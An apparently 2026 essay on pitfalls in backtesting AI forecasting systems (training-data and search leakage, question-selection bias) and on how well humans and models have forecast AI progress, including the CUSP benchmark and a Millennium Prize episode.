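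The instructions that a company adds to its chatbot can also contain information about events after the model's training cutoff. Claude's instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Testing on events after the release date is therefore safer than testing on events after the cutoff, provided the company doesn't change the model or its instructions after release.

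### Search results from after the forecast date

Most forecasting systems search the web, so backtesters restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date. The restriction often fails. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group, and limited the results to pages dated between January and September 2024. The results included a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

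Even when a search returns only pages that really are old, later events may affect which ones appear, because today's search engine chooses them. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Gwern Branwen argued in a comment on *AI forecasting bots incoming* that if Israel attacked Iran, older articles predicting an attack would rise in the rankings, and many that argued the opposite would disappear.

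El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return information from after the cutoff date. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, fetched about 100 pages for each through Google's date filter, and had a language model grade every page for such leaks. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major leak, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some pages had changed since their stated date, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Others were old articles with new headlines in the sidebar. One timeline of the conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

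On 93 questions whose answers had leaked, the model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.242 when given clean pages and 0.108 when given only pages with serious leaks. This gap somewhat overstates the effect of leakage, because a real system would find the leaky pages mixed in with dozens of clean ones.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, ran a more realistic test. They saved search results in September 2026 while the questions were still open, then repeated the searches with date filters on after the questions had settled. The repeated results from Exa, a search service, came close to stating the outcome for 92% of 60 questions. For Serper, which returns Google's results, the figure was 43%, close to what El Lahib and colleagues found for Google. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 with the results saved earlier and 0.080 with Exa's later ones (lower is better).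 The market scored 0.176 on the larger set from which the 60 questions came, so leakage made a forecaster that was worse than the market look far better.

Careful testers add more filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers: the search engine's date filter, a language model that checks each result for later information, date limits on other tools, and a block on pages that reveal how the question resolved. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 137 of 10,000 results still leaked later information after filtering. Even this low rate per result could affect many forecasts. If a system reads 50 results per forecast and leaks are independent, about half of its forecasts will include at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would reduce the share of forecasts affected.

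Filtering can also make a test too easy. If a misleading article was later corrected, the filter removes it, and the forecaster never sees the bad evidence that a person would have had to deal with at the time.

### Questions whose selection gives away the answer

Paleka and colleagues explain logical leakage with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller can already grade the reply, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2040.

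Questions about AI releases often reveal their answers just by being in a test made up of resolved questions. One prediction market asked whether xAI would release its model Grok 4 before the end of 2025. It resolved yes on 22 July, according to *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). Suppose that on 1 August a tester collects every AI question that has resolved so far and asks a model to forecast the answers as of 1 May. The Grok 4 question could resolve yes on any day of the year but could resolve no only on 31 December, so it can be in the test only if the answer is yes. A system that works this out can answer 100% and get a perfect score on the question without knowing anything about xAI.

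The selection also distorts the scores of honest forecasters. If 100 such questions each have a 30% chance of a yes by the end of July and a 70% chance by the end of December, about 30 of them will enter the test, all resolved yes. A forecaster who correctly gave 70% to each would look badly underconfident. Tuning a system on this test would make it predict that AI capabilities will arrive sooner than they do. The remedy is to include only questions whose deadlines have passed, whatever the answer.

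Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers like this. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related problem, since the reports are mostly about things that happened. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. The researchers trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from the same set and gave it no news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time. CUSP's questions, which a model wrote from the abstracts of published papers, raise a similar concern.

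### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The simplest remedy for leakage from training data is to tell the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, of which 201 had resolved before all the models' training cutoffs and 276 after all of them. The researchers told the models to use no information from after 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on both sets.

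People found the two sets about equally hard. The Metaculus community's early forecasts had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. The models averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics, where it closed 33%, perhaps because a model sees far more text about an election than about a company's quarterly figures.

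Reading the models' explanations didn't expose the problem. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a question at length before answering, gave explanations free of later information 98.8% of the time. Yet their remaining gap was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models.

Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff of January 2025, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored a worse 0.204, even though it was slightly better on questions that were new to both. DeepSeek's model may have remembered outcomes, or its training may have covered more of the events leading up to them. The instruction ruled out both kinds of knowledge, so it failed either way. But the difference matters when correcting an ordinary backtest score, because a model can legitimately use background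 knowledge that dates from before the forecast.

### Estimating how much leakage a score contains

A common check compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff and treats a drop in accuracy as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, then split the questions by date. Four of the five did significantly better on the older half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. The models couldn't have memorized the outcomes, but their general knowledge was more current for the earlier months.

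Asking a model more questions from before its cutoff wouldn't show how much leakage affects its score. Zhang and Stadie prove that a model that scores 0.10 on these questions could score anywhere from 0.10 to 1 without leakage, and the scores alone can't narrow that range.

They also work out how much a partial memory is worth. Let h be the forecast the model would have made honestly and x the outcome, and suppose that leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from h to x. The new Brier score is

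(1 − w)² × (h − x)²

Suppose a model without leaked information would have given a probability of 0.4 to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the score falls to 0.09, which removes three quarters of the error. The score improves most where the original forecast was worst, so leakage inflates measured accuracy most on questions with surprising outcomes.

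To estimate the total inflation, a tester needs something to compare the scores with. One method is to look for a sudden rise in error at the training cutoff, because general knowledge should fade gradually while memorized outcomes stop at once. Another is to subtract the change in error of a similar model that can't have seen the outcomes. The tester then adjusts the measured Brier score by adding the estimated inflation.

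Zhang and Stadie tested the methods by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of the model on the same 95 million tokens of text, with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions mixed in. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. A single document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. Questions without such documents showed no gain. The first method found a jump at the right date in the leaky copy and no significant jump in the other.

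Among public models, there was one clear jump, of 0.078, at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). A second comparison put that jump at 0.034, which was not significant. Three other leading models showed no significant jumps at their cutoffs, but that part of the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11. Superforecasters led the market on ForecastBench by only 0.017, so a model could pass this check and still have enough leakage to produce a false claim of parity.

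### Checking an explanation claim by claim

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, examine the model's stated reasons instead. Their method splits an explanation into individual claims, finds when each became public, and estimates how much each affected the forecast. These estimates are Shapley values, which average a claim's effect over all possible orders of adding the claims. The leakage rate is the leaked claims' share of the total effect.

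A forecast supposedly made in April 2026 might say that some system would score 83% on OSWorld-Verified by June. Its explanation might cite the April record of 79.6%, the recent rate of improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8's score of 83.4%, which Anthropic published in May. If the effects of these claims are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the leakage rate is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%, because only the third claim uses information from after April.

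Zhang and colleagues applied this to three models and 2,769 questions. Of these, 827 resolved after every model's training cutoff, so any real leak on them had to come from search. The leakage rate on these questions was 16.7% to 18.5% with date-filtered search and at most 0.6% without search. On the older questions, a system that checks each claim and discards those containing information from after the forecast date cut the rate by 83 to 89%, for example from 13.1% to 1.8% for Qwen3.5. It also worsened that model's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, though some of the lost accuracy had presumably come from leaks.

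Checking the claims in a forecast's explanation is a good way to catch leaks from search, because a retrieved fact usually appears there. It is much less effective at catching leaks from the model's memory. Li and colleagues found that a forecast can benefit from knowing the outcome even when its explanation shows no sign of that knowledge, so there may be no leaked claim to check.

### Two claims of human-level accuracy

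In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) announced FiveThirtyNine, a bot built on GPT-4o that they called superhuman. On 177 past Metaculus questions, it had a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the crowd. Before a statistical correction, the bot had scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had received the same correction. FutureSearch acknowledged that much of its own work would be obsolete if such a simple bot were superhuman.

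Danny Halawi, whose own system had come near the accuracy of human crowds that year, ran the bot's code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. Halawi also found that GPT-4o could name the person who became Speaker of the US House at the end of October 2023, which answered a question in the Metaculus data. The bot's makers replied that they had screened for leaks more carefully than critics assumed, and they stood by their claim that the bot was "superhuman". Their screening may well have been careful, but the bot's lead of 0.002 isn't good evidence of superhuman skill when it became a deficit of 0.054 on new questions. Halawi's test was also a backtest, so any leakage in it should have helped the bot.

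The AIA Forecaster, from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, provides stronger evidence. On past ForecastBench questions it scored 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the superforecaster median (lower is better). Alur and colleagues had also already addressed FutureSearch's objection by applying the same kind of correction to the superforecasters' forecasts, and their system still scored better.

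They estimated that 1.65% of their search results leaked. When they removed every forecast that a language model had flagged as suspicious, the score of a simpler version of the system rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. When they instead replaced the forecasts on the most suspicious questions with 50%, it rose to 0.1166. But both checks relied on the model's flags, and a manual audit of 502 search records found that the model had missed 9 of 25 leaks. The lead over the superforecasters was only 0.0034, so a few undetected leaks on surprising outcomes could account for it. Stadie, who co-wrote this report, later co-wrote both 2026 papers on measuring leakage.

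The system was also tested live in August 2025, on 64 markets that closed within days. It scored 0.1002 and the market scored 0.1111, but Alur and colleagues say the sample is too small to tell the two apart. The result makes it unlikely that the system's accuracy came mostly from leakage, but it doesn't show that the system matches superforecasters, none of whom took part.

### What a live test costs

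A live test, such as ForecastBench or FutureEval, rules out leaked outcomes because the outcomes don't exist yet, but most questions are slow to resolve. Alur and colleagues drew 250 open markets a night for a week and had only 64 outcomes by 26 August. Tao and colleagues chose questions that would close within 14 days and got 144 scored questions from two weeks of collection.

A live test also needs many questions. Suppose the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. A tester would then need about 1,800 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 at the usual significance threshold. That is 12 batches the size of Tao and colleagues', or nearly six months of collection. With 64 questions, the tester could reliably detect only differences above 0.05. Few questions about AI capabilities resolve within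 two weeks, and a year-ahead forecast takes a year to score however many questions the tester collects.

### When a strict backtest is still informative

A strict backtest uses questions that opened after the model's release and evidence that someone saved before the outcomes. Tao and colleagues' saved searches make this possible, and *Hindcast* (2026) similarly replays old Polymarket questions with only the Reddit posts that existed at the time. But no such questions exist on the day a company releases a model. Paleka and colleagues note that cutoffs are moving closer to release dates and that new models replace old ones sooner, which leaves fewer usable months. The history of AI progress before 2025 is therefore mostly useless for a strict test of current models.

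Strict backtests are best for comparing versions of a system. With the same saved evidence, Tao and colleagues found that changing the search service moved one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 between the best and worst of four models. A developer can use this kind of comparison to learn in an afternoon where to focus. Comparing a system with people is harder because replayed tests may not give the same results as live ones. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, says that their agreement "remains unknown".

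A bad backtest result is easier to believe than a good one, because leakage usually improves scores. The AIA Forecaster did worse than the market on a second set of past questions, scoring 0.126 to the market's 0.111 (lower is better), and leakage is unlikely to explain that.

Even without leaks, a backtest on a single period can reward a lucky guess about that period. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a set of coins that share an unknown bias. Either all of them land heads two thirds of the time or all of them land heads one third of the time, and the two cases are equally likely. The honest forecast for every coin is 50%, which has a logarithmic score of 0.69, where lower is better. A forecaster who always says two thirds expects 0.64 if the bias is towards heads and 0.87 if it is towards tails, which is worse on average but still beats the honest forecast in one of the two cases.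 In AI forecasting, the shared bias is the overall pace of progress. A system that always expects rapid progress would do well on dozens of questions from a fast year and badly on those from a slow one, so testers should use several separate periods.

### What to demand of a backtested score

Testers should publish the release date of each model in the system and the dates when each question opened, reached its deadline and resolved. Every question should have opened after the last model's release, and every deadline should have passed before the testers chose the questions. The evidence should come from an archive saved before the outcomes. If the testers instead used ordinary search with a date filter, they should have had people audit a sample for leaks, and should report both the share of questions and the share of pages with a leak.

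Evaluators should compare the system's forecasts with market or crowd forecasts from the same day, apply the same statistical corrections to both, and report the score with an uncertainty interval. Anyone who claims that a system matches human experts should also report results from a live test, on questions that were unresolved when the system answered them, and state how large a difference that test could have missed.

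## Whether models can forecast AI progress itself

A forecasting system that matches professionals on questions about elections and protests may still be poor at predicting AI progress. People who forecast well in general have often expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, and forecasting systems use much of the same evidence and many of the same methods.

### How people have done

According to Longterm Wiki, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term dangers, including AI, in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of their predictions were about AI benchmarks and could soon be checked against results. Both groups underestimated progress on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the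 Future of AI Research*.

The institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. As a reader pointed out, the section had only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast was off by about three, but the model's five correct answers still matched the forecast for 2030.

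In spring 2026 the panel forecast a measure from the research group METR, the longest software task that an AI model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

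*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists many such misses, including some of Todd's own. In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected a lower score. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better.

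However, a review written in October of forecasts for December can identify only the forecasts that were too low. The best score on a benchmark rarely goes down, so a forecast is shown to be too low as soon as a model beats it, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the deadline passes. Todd's forecast that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may still prove too high. A list of misses compiled before the deadline will therefore look more one-sided than the full set of forecasts, although the miss on FrontierMath is large regardless.

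The 2025 AI Digest survey doesn't have this problem, because its organisers resolved every question after the year had ended. Epoch AI compares its median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | Machine-learning engineering | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
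| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The four percentage forecasts were off by an average of 10 points, and one of them was too high. These respondents did much better on FrontierMath than most of the LEAP panel, who answered months later and expected less than 32% by the end of the following year.

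The respondents were mostly people who followed the AI Digest's newsletter or social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their optimism about AI doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, since the forecasts of those who expected this to happen later were slightly more accurate, though not significantly so. The way they made their forecasts may matter more. Epoch AI read the reasons that respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and suspects that many judged the benchmark hard without extrapolating its past scores. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

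### What CUSP tested

CUSP is the largest direct test of whether models can predict scientific advances. Wu and colleagues built it from 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, of which 1,141 were in AI. They turned these into four kinds of task: judging whether an advance will happen by a certain date, choosing from four options the method that will achieve it, proposing a method, and naming the month when the advance will become public. The table gives results for events after each model's knowledge cutoff.

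| Model | Cutoff | Yes-or-no accuracy (chance 50%) | Choice of method (chance 25%) | Median date error | Date score (best 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 6.5 months late | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jan 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 13 months late | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Jul 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 10 months late | 0.328 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 26 months late | 0.178 |
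| GPT-OSS | Jun 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 12 months late | 0.336 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | Dec 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 4 months late | 0.500 |

Newer models are much better at choosing the method, but all six are near chance at judging whether an advance will happen. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a lack of foresight. But GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on events from before its cutoff. If a model can't pick out advances published before its cutoff, its low score on later events may be due more to the questions than to a lack of foresight.

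CUSP's questions are unusual because they pair real advances with altered versions that count as not having happened. One asks whether, by December 2025, a method would show that a certain type of opioid drug strengthens the effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, reasoning that such a specific finding had a low base rate (the share of similar cases in which the event happened). The right answer was yes, because the question came from a paper that reported this result. GPT-5.4's reasoning would be sound in ordinary forecasting, since most findings that could be described in such detail never appear, but a low base rate does not help distinguish CUSP's real advances from the altered versions.

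Wu and colleagues add that the models did worse than always answering no, which would have been right 57% of the time. That comparison seems unfair, because they corrected the models' scores for any tendency to favour yes or no, and a constant answer should score 50% after such a correction.

They also compared GPT-4o with people on 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background documents. The people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%. The people scored 67% on the choice of method and 0.65 on dates, while GPT-4o scored 40% and 0.54. The people took part after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip any they recognised, but may still have had a general sense of what had happened since.

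GPT-4o was also an old model by then. At choosing methods, GPT-5.4 beats GPT-4o by 26 percentage points on the whole test, which is about as much as the people beat GPT-4o by on the AI questions, so the people might no longer be ahead on that task. On yes-or-no questions, the newer models are no better than GPT-4o, so the people may still be ahead.

### Why the late dates are weak evidence

All six models named dates that were too late on CUSP's date questions. Those questions cover only advances that had already happened by March 2026, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would look late. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models make the same mistake people have made about AI.

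Suppose there are many possible advances, each with the same constant chance of appearing in any month, and half of them will have appeared after 10 months. A calibrated forecaster who has to give one date names month 10 for all of them. The share that appears within t months is

1 − 2^(−t/10)

The collection ends seven months after GPT-5.4's cutoff, and the test includes only the 38% of advances that had appeared by then. Half of these appeared within 3.1 months of the cutoff. The forecaster's median error is therefore 10 − 3.1 = 6.9 months, slightly more than GPT-5.4's 6.5, even though her forecasts were calibrated. GPT-5.4 may have underestimated the pace of progress, but this result can't show it.

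The same selection explains why LLaMA 3.3 has the best date score. It is the weakest of the six models on yes-or-no questions and on the choice of method, but it tends to name early dates, and the test contains only advances that came early enough to be included. Wu and colleagues found that always naming the average date of the events in GPT-5.4's test would have scored 0.857, more than three times GPT-5.4's own score. Nobody could have used that rule at the time, because it requires knowing which advances the test would include.

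The models' average date score was higher for AI (0.481) than for biology (0.272), physics (0.236) or chemistry (0.198). A constant error of about seven months would give a score of 0.481, and one of 13 months would give 0.272. The models may know more about the pace of AI research, or they may simply name earlier dates for AI than for other fields, which would also raise their score on this test.

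Questions written before the outcome are fairer, but early results will still make forecasts look too late, because the first timing questions to resolve are always those where the event happened soon. Wu and colleagues asked the OSWorld-Verified question without knowing whether the answer was months or years away. Going by developers' published scores, every model's date was too late. If only models without added software count, the answer is August, and some of the forecast dates could have been right.

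A better design is to fix the date and ask for the score, as CUSP does in its question about Humanity's Last Exam, because the result can then be higher or lower than the forecast. The human forecasts for LEAP and the AI Digest survey were mostly of this kind, so their errors are better evidence of a tendency to expect slow progress than anything in CUSP's date questions.

### Predicting benchmark scores and experiments

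Models do better on narrower questions about AI research, such as predicting benchmark scores from descriptions. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* tests this with EVALCAST, a dataset of 2,290 descriptions. GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.7 points for papers from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 points for papers from 2025. Always predicting the average score would have been off by 21.4 and 23.0 points, so GPT-5 removes about a third of the error, on recent papers as well as on older ones it might remember. An earlier version of the paper, which called the dataset PRECOG, reported an average error of 14.6 points.

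In a small trial, seven PhD students made 20 predictions each, with an average error of 19.6 points. Using the average score as the prediction gave an error of 21.7 points. GPT-5 had a smaller error than the students on the same questions. But all the scores in the dataset belong to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the task is to judge how hard a new test will be for a familiar model. Capability forecasters usually try to predict how well a future model will do on a familiar test.

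In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict which of two research ideas will work better, such as which of two methods will get around a chatbot's safeguards more often. They took the ideas and results from conference papers. At least one idea in each test pair came from after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding older papers. It then picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

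Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% even with the search tool, and other leading models of the time did little better. These scores may still reflect some predictive ability, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than guessing. The researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored only 25%.

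They also recruited 25 researchers in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs. The majority vote of five specialists was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). If the two scores were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 13% of the time. The experts' score shows that the task is hard, but the system's lead over them is less certain than the percentages make it look.

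Wen and colleagues then tested the system on 35 ideas whose results nobody had published, so it couldn't have memorized the answers. The system scored 63.6%. If each idea provided about one comparison, the 95% interval would run from roughly 48% to 80%, so this test alone doesn't show that the system does better than chance.

Two papers from 2026 extend this work. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model on results from public leaderboards. It picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. The main test set isn't limited to results from after the models' training cutoffs, so some of this accuracy could come from memory.

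*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 2,653 real experiments that had taken more than 171,000 hours on high-end AI chips. Each experiment changed something about how an AI model was trained or run, such as the mix of training data. Claude predicted how much each change would help, and the paper measured how well its ranking matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average match was 0.51 when Claude was given only a description of the experiment, and 0.77 when it was also given the results of earlier experiments in the same setting.

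Results from other settings also helped, raising the match from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate comparison. Increasing the model's reasoning effort helped much less. In one setting, going from low to maximum effort improved the match only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding past results at low effort raised it to 0.89. The lack of relevant data evidently limited the model more than its reasoning ability did.

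Models can therefore learn to predict which changes will work, especially from records of earlier attempts. This is useful for deciding which experiments to run. But most of these experiments involved a single change to a fixed set-up, and none of the tests measured whether models can predict how fast the whole field will move. That pace depends on how many such experiments companies run, how much computing power they buy and when they release the results.

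### The Millennium Prize forecasts of 2026

Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems since 2000. Todd had given 7% for December 2027. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

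On 8 September, three days after an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, Willison (2026) reported in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI had resolved the problem with an unreleased model. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

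On 6 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Even after that, a week before the full hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to a post by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Terence Tao suggested in October that people and AI might prove the full hypothesis by 2050, the Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports.

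A forecast of 5% for an event that happens gets a very poor Brier score of 0.90, but whether the event counts as happening depends on the question's resolution rule. A question that Metaculus (2024) opened in October 2024 requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The median date among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's proof wouldn't meet that rule, because he guided Claude towards the approach that worked. LEAP's question is much broader and also counts cases in which AI substantially assists. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, and its president told the BBC that the rules come from "a pre-AI era", according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI's result in September is closer to what most people would mean by AI solving a problem,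 because the company had instructed its agents to find a solution, as Smithsonian Magazine describes.

### One shared miss or a bad method

Astral Codex Ten gives two explanations for why good forecasters keep underestimating AI. Some experts think there is nothing wrong with the forecasters' methods. Events given a 5% probability should happen one time in 20, and because AI capabilities tend to rise together, misses that look separate may amount to one. Others think the usual method fails on AI. Good forecasters typically start from how often similar events happened in the past, then adjust a little for the present case. For AI, it may be better to reason from a general theory, such as scaling laws, which describe the regular relationship between the computing power used to train a model and its performance.

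Several unlikely milestones can be much more likely to happen in the same year if they are correlated. Suppose forecasters give each of ten AI milestones a 5% chance of happening in a certain year. If the milestones are independent, the chance that three or more happen is about 1%. Suppose instead that each milestone has a 32% chance in one year out of ten, when progress is fast, and a 2% chance in other years. The average is still 5%, so the forecasts are calibrated over many years, but the chance of three or more in the same year rises to nearly 7%. Someone who looked only at a fast year would think the forecasters were badly wrong.

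The second explanation fits the Millennium forecast well. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since the Clay Institute announced the prizes. That is about 4% a year, or 2% for the half year left in summer 2026. A forecaster who started there and adjusted upwards for recent progress in AI could easily arrive at 5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer remarks that one solved problem seems like little evidence to base a forecast on. The superforecaster replies that the question hadn't felt harder than others.

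AI forecasters seem to rely on past rates at least as much as people do. AI can ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit historical base rates, says de Neufville, who works with Preseen and considers this part of AI's main advantage over people. It probably is an advantage on questions with many precedents, but when an AI capability is new, the past rate mostly comes from a time when the capability didn't exist.

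A forecast based on past rates doesn't have to predict slow progress, though, because the forecaster has to choose which rate to use. On FrontierMath, for example, the record was 2.0% when the AI Digest survey opened. OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24% within weeks, and it was 40.7% by the end of 2025. Scores can't go above 100%, so forecasters often extrapolate the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper limit. If the log odds rise as much in 2026 as they did from 2.0% to 40.7%, the score at the end of the year will be 96%. Measuring the past rise from 24% instead gives 60%. The actual score was 94% by September, which makes the first forecast good and the second very poor, although they differ only in whether the past trend includes o3's jump.

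Todd describes a similar choice. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one, and the faster one continued.

Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute said to Astral Codex Ten that instructing an AI forecaster to assume fast AI progress doesn't fix the problem, because the system raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. Asking several AI forecasters may not help either. Astral Codex Ten reports that FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Similar systems that search the same web will often make the same mistakes, and the human forecasts they find there may add to those mistakes.

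If the misses come from a shared run of fast years, forecasts over a longer period should be too high about as often as too low. If the method is at fault, forecasts should keep coming out too low, especially for things AI has never done before. The human record somewhat favours a fault in the method, since forecasters in both the 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel underestimated progress. But the median forecasts for 2025 were fairly good, and the periods overlap. Even if one counts three separate periods in which forecasts were too low, unbiased forecasters would be too low in all three one time in eight.

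There is much less evidence about AI forecasters. The 5% is a single reported figure for people and AI systems together, and it became famous because it was wrong. If the method was bad and events it rates at 5% actually happen half the time, this outcome was ten times likelier than if 5% had been correct. That would be substantial evidence against the method if someone had chosen the question in advance to test it. The evidence is weaker when people pick out a striking miss afterwards and don't count the unlikely AI milestones that never happened.

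### Forty questions can be worth three

The obvious solution is to score AI forecasters on more questions about AI capabilities, but correlation limits how much they add. Let n be the number of questions and ρ the correlation between the scores on any two of them, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. If a single score has variance σ², the variance of the average score is

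(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent questions, it would be just σ² divided by their number. The effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise average, is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent questions is 40 / 12.7, or about three. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3 here. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but some correlation is likely. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are quite correlated with those on the survey's other three benchmarks, perhaps because all reflect the same general capability.

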